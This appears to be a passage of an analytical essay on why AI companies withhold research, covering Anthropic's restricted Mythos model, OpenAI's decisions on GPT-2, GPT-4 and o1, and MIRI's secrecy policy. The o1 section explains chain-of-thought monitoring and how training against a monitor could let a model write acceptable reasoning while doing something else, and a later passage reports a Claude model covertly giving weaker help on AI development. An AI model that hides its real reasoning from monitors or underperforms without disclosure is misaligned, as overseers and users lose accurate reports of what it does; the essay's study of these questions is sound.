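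It has since loosened those restrictions too. In August it offered Mythos 5 through its security product and started a $35 million fund for open-source software, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks.

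### Was it partly publicity?

Some people suspected that the restriction was a marketing device, as critics had when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped" because Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. The sceptic did not doubt all the results, but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much humans had helped.

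Anthropic also had a commercial interest in Glasswing. After the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. The programme therefore worked as a trial for some of the world's largest software buyers. By September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to persuade investors that business was growing while assuring governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Having a model too dangerous to release helps a company persuade investors, and restricting that model helps it reassure governments.

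Others thought the precaution was justified. The independent developer Simon Willison said so on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, answered critics who had called his coverage alarmist, and put himself at "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated. The British government's AI Security Institute partly answered the complaint that no outsider could check by testing the model itself. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported that the model improved on earlier ones and was significantly better at simulated attacks that required many steps.

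The most thorough public review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two days after Fable 5 went on sale. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch found that people who thought the two models were equal had often been looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

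The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded high and critical flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also came with up to $100 million of free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

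Epoch concluded that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that wide access without restrictions would force software makers to patch much faster. Its strongest evidence concerns the ability to exploit flaws, which Cheng and colleagues gave as a main reason for the restriction. If Anthropic exaggerated anything, it was probably the size of the improvement in finding flaws, which produced the more impressive headline numbers. Even if the restriction was good publicity, it could still have been the right decision.

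### The six questions applied to both cases

Anthropic's choice of which cryptography results to publish is the best evidence that it withheld the other one because of the danger. In July it released *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described improved attacks on two algorithms. The attacks did not affect any system in production. On 30 November it published theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms that an attacker could exploit only with a quantum computer that does not yet exist. It withheld the discovery that affects cryptography in use now. Any of these results would have impressed investors, so danger explains the choice much better than commercial value does. Anthropic's reason for withholding the methods is less clear, since it generally keeps capabilities research private anyway.

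Both companies also warned people who could respond to the danger. Besides the two governments, at least one large internet company had advance notice. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up many websites, wrote in a post quoted by Tsai that "we were briefed on something". Anthropic also gave Google, one of its main competitors in AI, access to Mythos Preview. A company that mainly wanted to keep its best model from rivals would be unlikely to do that, although a rival learns much less from using a model than from knowing how to build it.

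Patching an ordinary software flaw removes most of the need to keep it secret. But Anthropic has not always published on time. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still undisclosed after the 90-day limit. Anthropic may have had security reasons for the delay, but missing a deadline without explanation makes its later deadlines harder to trust.

The cryptography case has no deadline. The fix is to switch to the new standards, and Whitehouse said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. But the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read them later, and no upgrade can protect a message that someone has already copied. Some secrecy could therefore remain reasonable for years. If the companies still refused to publish once the old algorithms were gone and the old messages no longer mattered, safety would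 no longer justify the secrecy.

Companies that keep secrets for competitive advantage rarely keep the same kind of secret together with a rival. Either company could have published first and taken the credit for a major mathematical discovery, and both gave that up. They have not said that they shared their methods, so each may still be hiding something from its rival, and their joint silence also keeps other labs behind. But two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that a third could as well. That is a reason to repair the weaknesses quickly and not to count on a lasting lead. In September, Axios reports, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, an approach similar to Glasswing's.

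The losses are easier to see for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales and a large amount of computing time, though the $100 million in credits cost it less than $100 million to provide. In return, it gained publicity and future customers. The cryptographic weaknesses are much harder to turn into a product. DeepMind can use an unpublished training method in Gemini, but Anthropic and OpenAI can't improve a chatbot with a weakness in someone else's encryption. Both companies say they are also restricting their internal models from developing such attacks.

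Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing how few of the flaws it reported have a patch, since this is an awkward finding. The decision to withhold the exact discovery dates is harder to assess. The dates might help an adversary estimate how capable a model has to be to find the weaknesses. But they would also let outsiders check whether the companies reported the weaknesses as "promptly" as they say, and how long the public waited for a warning after the talks began in the summer.

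## OpenAI's stated reasons, from GPT-2 to o1

By the time OpenAI withheld its cryptographic methods in 2026, it had spent a decade explaining why it published less than it once promised, and its reasons had changed. In 2019 it held back its GPT-2 language model and cited only safety. In 2023 it kept nearly everything about how it built GPT-4 secret, citing both competition and safety. In 2024 it hid the reasoning of its o1 model from users and listed several reasons in no particular order.

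### The 2016 email and the 2018 Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever among its founders. They said in the blog post introducing it that it would "freely collaborate" with others in the field, according to Vincent's Verge article *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*.

Within weeks, Sutskever told the other founders that the openness should be temporary. He wrote to them on 2 January 2016 about an essay on the danger of a *hard takeoff*, a sudden jump from modest AI to extremely powerful AI. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a group that open-sources everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should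 benefit from AI once it existed. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI released the exchange on 5 March 2024, while preparing to fight a lawsuit from Musk (OpenAI, 2024). It chose which emails to show and wanted to prove that Musk had agreed. But Sutskever wrote the email long before the lawsuit, and before OpenAI had a product to protect, so it is good evidence that at least one founder had a safety reason for future secrecy from the start.

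OpenAI cut Sutskever's sentence short in the main text of its post. VentureBeat quoted the rest, in which he called sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". A new lab that competes with Google for staff has a selfish reason to let its researchers publish. In this email, then, Sutskever justified openness on competitive grounds and secrecy on safety grounds, the reverse of what people often assume.

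The public version came in the OpenAI Charter of 2018. OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research at the time, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing in the future and make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important. The clause does not mention rivals or revenue. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, and that it would need substantial resources. Anyone who accepts that can defend a commercial secret as a means to a safe outcome, much as a leading developer can use Bostrom's argument to defend its lead.

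### GPT-2 and its four releases

OpenAI first invoked the clause on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such models to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam, phishing and abusive posts on social media.

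OpenAI therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller model, and withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to talk about the implications.

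In May the experiment became a staged release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe the four steps. OpenAI released a model with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Synced (2019) dates the last step to 5 November. (OpenAI's earlier posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

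Between GPT-2 releases, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It also shared the larger models with four research partners under non-commercial agreements. The University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect GPT-2's text, and the University of Oregon studied the model's biases. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for them.

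Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's output. According to OpenAI, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small gain at the last step made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Staged release worked as intended here, because a partner measured the danger of the largest version before the public had it.

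On the forums, OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no sign that they were writing code to carry it out, and most seemed to understand little about machine learning. The discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement had prompted them, an effect close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

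Monitoring public forums would probably miss state-backed groups, which are unlikely to plan operations there, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The lack of visible misuse also does not show whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary, because the forums would have been quiet in either case.

### Replications and the charge of publicity

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models before, released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. The students argued that their release added little danger because many others could do the same. They also argued that large models were the best available tool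 for detecting text written by such models.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also made a copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI's hope of starting a conversation about restraint therefore had some basis. But a single group that disagrees can still release a model, and OpenAI's head start over the Brown students was about six months.

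Withholding GPT-2 would delay others far less today. According to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and in January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same quality in three hours for about $73. When a model's method is public, withholding the model only delays others, and the length of the delay depends on how expensive the model is to copy.

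Many academics thought OpenAI mainly wanted attention. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the day after the announcement that language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. The Next Web describes how the company briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had early access to the results while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

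OpenAI's representatives answered that they were worried about text generators in general and had never been certain that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. EFF, the digital rights group, did not say whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

Later judgements were milder. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a text generator in stages, still wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

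A wish for publicity explains the February announcement better than what OpenAI did over the next nine months. A company that only wanted headlines would not have needed to negotiate legal agreements with four universities and institutes or publish a tool for detecting its own model's output. Competitive secrecy explains even less, since OpenAI published a paper that students could use to rebuild the model. OpenAI did benefit from the attention, however, since the announcement ended by inviting readers excited about language models to apply for a job.

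### GPT-4 and the interview with Sutskever

OpenAI had much more to protect commercially by the time it announced GPT-4 in March 2023. It had set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion in it between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes what the model could do, such as pass a simulated bar exam with a score in the top tenth of test takers, and discusses its risks at length, from disinformation to cybersecurity. Its account of how GPT-4 was built says only that the model is a Transformer trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the computing power used, how it assembled the dataset, and the training method.

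One section of the GPT-4 Technical Report explains how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, which is useful to anyone planning an expensive training run. But its charts set GPT-4's computing power to 1 and show every other model's as a fraction of that, so readers can see that the prediction worked but not how much computing power GPT-4 needed.

OpenAI attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, but did not elaborate on either reason. It planned to share further technical details with other third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

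OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared what people would do with the model, though it published the method. In 2023 it sold access to GPT-4 but withheld the method, so the safety reason cannot be the same. Someone who wanted GPT-4 to write phishing emails could try it directly, subject to OpenAI's safeguards, and would have no use for the parameter count. The missing details would mainly help people build a similar model. Some of them might leave out the safeguards, and all of them might add to the race described in the acceleration argument, so there is a safety case for withholding the details. But these people include OpenAI's competitors, so withholding the details also benefits OpenAI commercially.

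The day after the announcement, Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to produce, and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He expected safety to become a stronger reason as models became powerful enough to make it easy to cause great harm.

When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing, Sutskever replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." He said it makes no sense to open-source AI if it is going to become extremely powerful. "Wrong" is an odd description of the plan in his 2016 email, in which he considered openness right for the early years, with secrecy to follow. Perhaps he was thinking of the founders' public promises, which had no time limit. He gave safety as the reason for closing eventually and competition as the main reason for closing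 at the time.

OpenAI may also have had a legal reason, beyond the two in the report, to withhold its training data. Language models train on text from the internet, much of it probably under copyright, and companies that made image generators were already facing lawsuits over their training data. Sutskever told Vincent that OpenAI kept its training data private for much the same reason as the number of parameters, because "training data is technology". He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material, but that does not prove OpenAI had a legal motive.

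Critics argued that the secrecy was itself a safety problem. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI said that people need to know what a model learned from to predict where it will fail, just as they wouldn't trust a self-driving car in snow if it had never trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that a company has every right to keep such things private, but asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes for a model they knew so little about. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but objected to individual companies making these decisions. She wanted independent third parties to have a larger role.

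Sutskever agreed that more people should study the models and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this purpose. That access partly answers Falcon's criticism but not Schmidt's, because a researcher who can send questions to GPT-4 still cannot see its training data.

### o1 and the hidden chain of thought

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. If someone asks how many ways six guests can be seated, the model might try a formula, notice that it has counted some arrangements twice and start again. OpenAI trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 solved an average of 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12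 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

Users of o1 see a model-written summary of its chain of thought, not the raw text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives a safety argument for this. The company would like to read the chain of thought to monitor the model, for instance for signs that it is manipulating the user. Monitoring only works if the text reflects how the model reaches its answer. OpenAI therefore cannot train the chain of thought to follow its content policies, since the model might then learn to write acceptable reasoning and do something else. But untrained reasoning may contain things that OpenAI does not want to show users, so it hides the text.

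In the next paragraph OpenAI says that it decided after weighing several factors, "including user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue" this kind of monitoring. It does not explain the competitive advantage, but the likely worry is easy to guess. A rival could collect thousands of o1's reasoning texts and train its own model to imitate them. (Other developers reproduced this style of reasoning anyway.)

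This safety argument is much more specific than the one for GPT-4, and its first half is convincing, because monitoring a model's reasoning is of little use if the company has trained the model to produce reasoning that will pass the monitor. The case for secrecy is weaker, because OpenAI could let outside researchers read the raw text without training the model to change it. Publishing the text could do indirect damage, since offensive passages would embarrass the company and tempt it to train the model to avoid them. That is a fair reason for keeping the text from the general public, but it depends on OpenAI's concern for its own reputation.

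The hidden text is also evidence about safety. If o1 planned to mislead a user, the plan might appear in the raw chain of thought but not in the summary, and the user would have to rely on OpenAI to notice and report it. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called it frustrating that OpenAI bills developers for reasoning text they can't see. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages and said it tries to make up for them by training the model to repeat any useful ideas from the text in its answer.

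### The Musk trial and OpenAI's practice in 2026

Sutskever predicted in 2023 that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, on 31 January 2025, Altman took nearly the opposite view. When a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would consider publishing its research, he liked the idea and said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had just unsettled the industry with a strong model that anyone could download. Competition had become an argument for sharing more, as it had been for recruitment in 2016.

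Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026. He testified that he had wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source nonprofit", according to Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. His lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI abandoned its commitment to open source and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI's side replied that Musk had donated without conditions.

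The trial did not settle why OpenAI became more secretive. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

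Molo's date fits the GPT-4 report, which appeared in the same year as the Microsoft deal and gave competition as a reason for withholding details. It fits poorly with the earlier history, because OpenAI predicted in 2018 that it would publish less and withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Both sides could be partly right. The founders may have expected to become less open for safety reasons, and the company may then have done so sooner and more thoroughly because so much money was at stake.

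In 2026 OpenAI still withholds basic facts about how it trains its models, as the Stanford report found. It publishes test results for its models and a framework for managing their risks, but it declined to comment on its current approach to aligning very powerful AI with human aims, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The Charter's forecast that OpenAI would publish less has come true, though Sutskever's interview suggests that competition contributed more to this than the Charter forecast. Its forecast about sharing safety research has come true only in part.

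OpenAI also issued new principles in 2026, which allow for periods when it must "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* interprets this line as reserving the right to restrict access to its models. OpenAI's initial limits on Astra's hacking abilities are a restriction of this kind, and are closer to its treatment of GPT-2 than of GPT-4.

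### The three decisions compared

The six questions give different answers for the three models.

| Question | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-4 (2023) | o1 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard or market value? | Withheld the model that people might misuse | Withheld the details that help others build a similar model | Hid all raw reasoning, even on harmless subjects |
| Who may see it? | Four research partners | Third parties, not named in the report | No outsiders mentioned |
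| What ends the withholding? | A review after six months, then evidence on misuse | No stated end | No stated end |
| Should rivals withhold too? | Yes, and OpenAI helped to organise talks on shared norms | Yes, in Sutskever's view, once AI is powerful enough | No stated view |
| Cost and own use? | Scorn from researchers, and no product to sell | Criticism, but paying customers | Complaints, but paying customers |
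| Safety findings? | Published results on misuse, bias and detection | Published a long account of risks, without the training data | Published test results, without the raw reasoning |

GPT-2 is the clearest case of withholding research for safety. OpenAI said in advance when it would review the decision, and it released the full model after its partners' results and the little sign of misuse on forums had reassured it. It also released a detection tool, even though it acknowledged that the tool could help people evade detection. The final release was easier because others had replicated the model, so keeping it secret was by then of little use to anyone.

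For GPT-4, the answer to the third question counts most against the safety reason. The fear that others would build a similar model should fade once many of them have, and OpenAI could have promised to publish the details then. But a commercial secret loses its value at about the same time, so even that promise would not have fully distinguished the two motives.

The questions are least useful for o1. A company would hide every chain of thought from the public, even on harmless topics, whether it wanted to protect its monitoring or stop rivals from copying its model's reasoning. The best remaining clue is whether the company lets outside evaluators read the raw text. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement could do so without giving the text to a competitor, so neither motive is a good reason to refuse access.

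Unlike the table, Sutskever's interview ranks OpenAI's reasons, with competition above safety. The ranking doesn't show whether either reason alone would have been enough for OpenAI to withhold GPT-4's details. Suppose OpenAI had put the scientific value of publishing them at 10 points. If competition counted for 12 points against publishing and safety for 5, competition alone would have been enough. If they counted for 7 and 5, OpenAI withheld the details only because it had both reasons. If they counted for 15 and 12, either would have been enough.

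Sutskever's account rules out a split of 5 points for competition and 12 for safety, at least as he saw the decision. With that split, OpenAI would have withheld the details for safety even if it had no rivals, and would have published them if rivals had been its only worry. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* names both reasons without ranking them, which leaves this flattering possibility open.

His ranking is also more believable than an unranked list of reasons because it didn't flatter OpenAI. Like Hassabis, he could have given only the nobler reason. He was one person speaking in an interview, and others at the company may have weighed the reasons differently. But "not yet" is a claim about timing that someone can check. If OpenAI now thinks safety matters more than competition, it should be able to say when that changed and what it began to withhold or publish as a result.

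In the o1 announcement, OpenAI does not rank its reasons. The list begins with "including", so there may have been other factors. Readers who think OpenAI hid o1's reasoning for safety and readers who think it did so to hold off competitors can quote the same sentence.

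## Withholding capabilities research to slow the field: MIRI and Anthropic

OpenAI cited safety as a reason to keep GPT-4's training method secret but did not say how publication would cause harm. One explanation is the acceleration argument, which two organisations have relied on more openly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities research. The same reason is much harder to assess in Anthropic's case because MIRI had no product to protect, while Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

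### The premises of the acceleration argument

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Publishing capabilities research makes other developers progress faster than they otherwise would.
2. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work before AI becomes dangerous.
3. The lost time does more harm than the publication does good.

So developers should withhold their capabilities research. People who make the argument often leave out the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

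DeepMind's 2022 paper on its language model Chinchilla is a good example of how publication can speed up other labs. It showed that labs had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's previous large model and performed better, with about the same computing power used for training. Any lab that read the paper could get more out of its computing budget without repeating the experiments.

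How much time a paper saves its readers depends on how soon they would have made the discovery themselves. A rival three months from the same discovery saves three months at most. Other developers reproduced o1's style of reasoning even though OpenAI hid the raw text, so secrecy sometimes delays rivals very little. Publication also saves no time for readers who can't use the result, which matters a good deal for MIRI.

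The link between speed and safety is plausible too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. But some years are more useful for safety research than others. Suppose researchers can't study the worst problems until AI reaches a certain level in seven years, and AI becomes dangerous in ten. They have three years to work. If publication brings both dates forward by a year, they still have three years, but if it brings forward only the date when AI becomes dangerous, they have two.

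MIRI and Anthropic disagree about how useful it is to gain time before very capable models exist. Anthropic thinks this time is less useful because much safety research needs those models. MIRI's research was conceptual and could start at once. MIRI also believed that some insights could come only after others had matured, in which case hiring more people later would not make up for lost years.

### MIRI's policy of 2018

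MIRI tried to work out how to make a very capable AI system do what its designers intend. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* described it as the largest group that worked purely on existential risk from AI, and said it focused on mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce. MIRI called its aim *deconfusion*, which means making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. One result was *logical induction*, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved.

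In 2017 MIRI began a programme in which its researchers built software to test their ideas. They hoped to find a different foundation for machine learning that would make systems transparent from the start. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, who ran the institute at the time, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". This reversed the usual practice among research groups, since results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit.

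Soares used two comparisons to explain why safety research might need to be withheld. *Interval arithmetic* calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory doesn't recognise pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that do. Soares couldn't tell in advance which of the two MIRI's insights would resemble, and thought this called for caution and possibly very long delays.

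He also thought the worry about acceleration was slowing down MIRI's own researchers. Some avoided promising ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas were dangerous. MIRI experimented with closed retreats and research rooms, where everyone understood that conversations would stay private, and participants reported that they could think more freely. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its effects only if they wanted to release it.

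Several of MIRI's other reasons had nothing to do with danger. Writing for outsiders took time, and Soares doubted that they would get much out of half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose discoveries about electromagnetism became far more useful after James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. He also expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably. MIRI therefore had mixed reasons for secrecy even though it had no product, and a sceptic could add that secrecy spared it from defending its ideas in public.

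MIRI was frank about the costs, which it expected to be substantial:

- It would have fewer chances to try out possible recruits by collaborating with them.
- Visitors and researchers elsewhere would give it less useful feedback.
- Researchers outside MIRI would miss insights that could have helped them.
- Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would cause social friction and administrative work.

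MIRI planned to work hard on the recruitment problem and was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, but it expected to bear the other drawbacks in full. It said these drawbacks were why it hadn't adopted the policy years earlier.

The weakest part of MIRI's case was the claim that anyone could use its results to build more capable AI. Soares admitted that machine-learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction, and that most people outside MIRI would probably regard the new work as academic. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that MIRI had nevertheless checked anxiously that logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it. This suggests that MIRI was overcautious but sincere, since an organisation that used danger as an excuse would have had little reason to check a theorem that nobody wanted to steal.

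In December 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017 and said its research leaders were looking for more promising ones. In January 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Secrecy by default matters much less to an organisation whose main work is to persuade people. Most of the private research remains unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether publishing it would have sped anyone up, but that seems unlikely given that the work disappointed even the people who had believed in it most.

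MIRI had planned to share its understanding once it was clear enough to be useful, but had no plan for ideas that never reached that point. If those ideas were dead ends, publishing them might have saved other safety researchers from repeating the work, with little risk of helping anyone build stronger AI.

### What Anthropic withholds and what it publishes

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) separates the company's capabilities research from two kinds of safety research. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work and tries to understand what happens inside the models. Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It did not mention competitors' products or its own revenue.

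Several of Anthropic's founders had done capabilities research at OpenAI. They had worked out *scaling laws*, which describe how models improve predictably with more computing power and data, and their team had led the training of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2.

Anthropic has published much of its safety research, including work on interpretability and on provoking models into bad behaviour. It also published Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. This reduces the need for human feedback, so competitors could use it to make better chatbots more cheaply. A company that cared only about its lead would have had a reason to keep the method secret.

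But the acceleration argument also seems to count against publishing Constitutional AI, because a more helpful model attracts customers and investment. Anthropic acknowledged that alignment techniques are often economically valuable, but defended work on them as a foundation for making stronger models safe. In effect, it judged that the safety benefit outweighed the acceleration. That may be right, but Anthropic makes this judgement itself, and it can class a borderline method as alignment or capabilities depending on whether it wants to publish.

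### The first version of Claude

The best evidence that Anthropic meant what it said is that it held back the first version of Claude before it had a large business. It finished training the model in the spring of 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chose to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. In March 2023, Anthropic said it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

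This fits the acceleration argument well, because an impressive public model spurs rivals less once similar models are on the market. Waiting probably also hurt Anthropic commercially, since ChatGPT became a household name before Claude was released. Anthropic may also have had ordinary reasons to wait, such as being a small company without the staff or computing power to serve many customers.

The end of the delay is less informative about Anthropic's motives. By March 2023, releasing Claude would have sped up others less than it would have earlier, and holding it back would have lost Anthropic more business because customers had started to choose their suppliers. A company that cared about acceleration would have released it at about the same time as one that cared about sales.

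Some people at Anthropic apparently had a compromise in mind. A commenter on the forum version of the essay *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front, so that its safety research remained relevant, but not at the very front, where it would intensify the race. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the same impression, then released models such as Claude 3 Opus that the company itself described as advancing the frontier. The first account is second-hand and the critic is hostile, so neither proves that Anthropic made a promise, but the company did not stay behind the frontier, whatever it intended in 2023.

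### Anthropic's use of the argument in 2026

Anthropic still presents its research to the public mainly through teams that work on alignment, interpretability, security and AI's effects on society. It also still uses the acceleration argument. For example, it defended redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by saying they removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

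In June 2026, Anthropic extended the argument from its own papers to its customers' research. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Unlike the restrictions on hacking and biology, this one would be invisible to the user. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

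Anthropic gave two reasons for enforcing the restriction, both in a single sentence. Customers who used Claude to develop competing models were already breaking its terms of service, and enforcement would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The commercial rule and the acceleration argument therefore apply to the same customers.

The covert limits drew fierce criticism. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let its own staff use its best model for frontier research. He thought the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Anthropic apologised within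 a day or so and made the restriction visible but, as Willison noted, did not remove it.

Hiding the restriction might have made it harder to evade, but otherwise had nothing to do with slowing anyone down safely. It would also have misled honest users whom the filter caught by mistake. Howard's objection is more important because it also applies to the visible version of the restriction and to unpublished papers.

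### Does the argument simply favour whoever leads?

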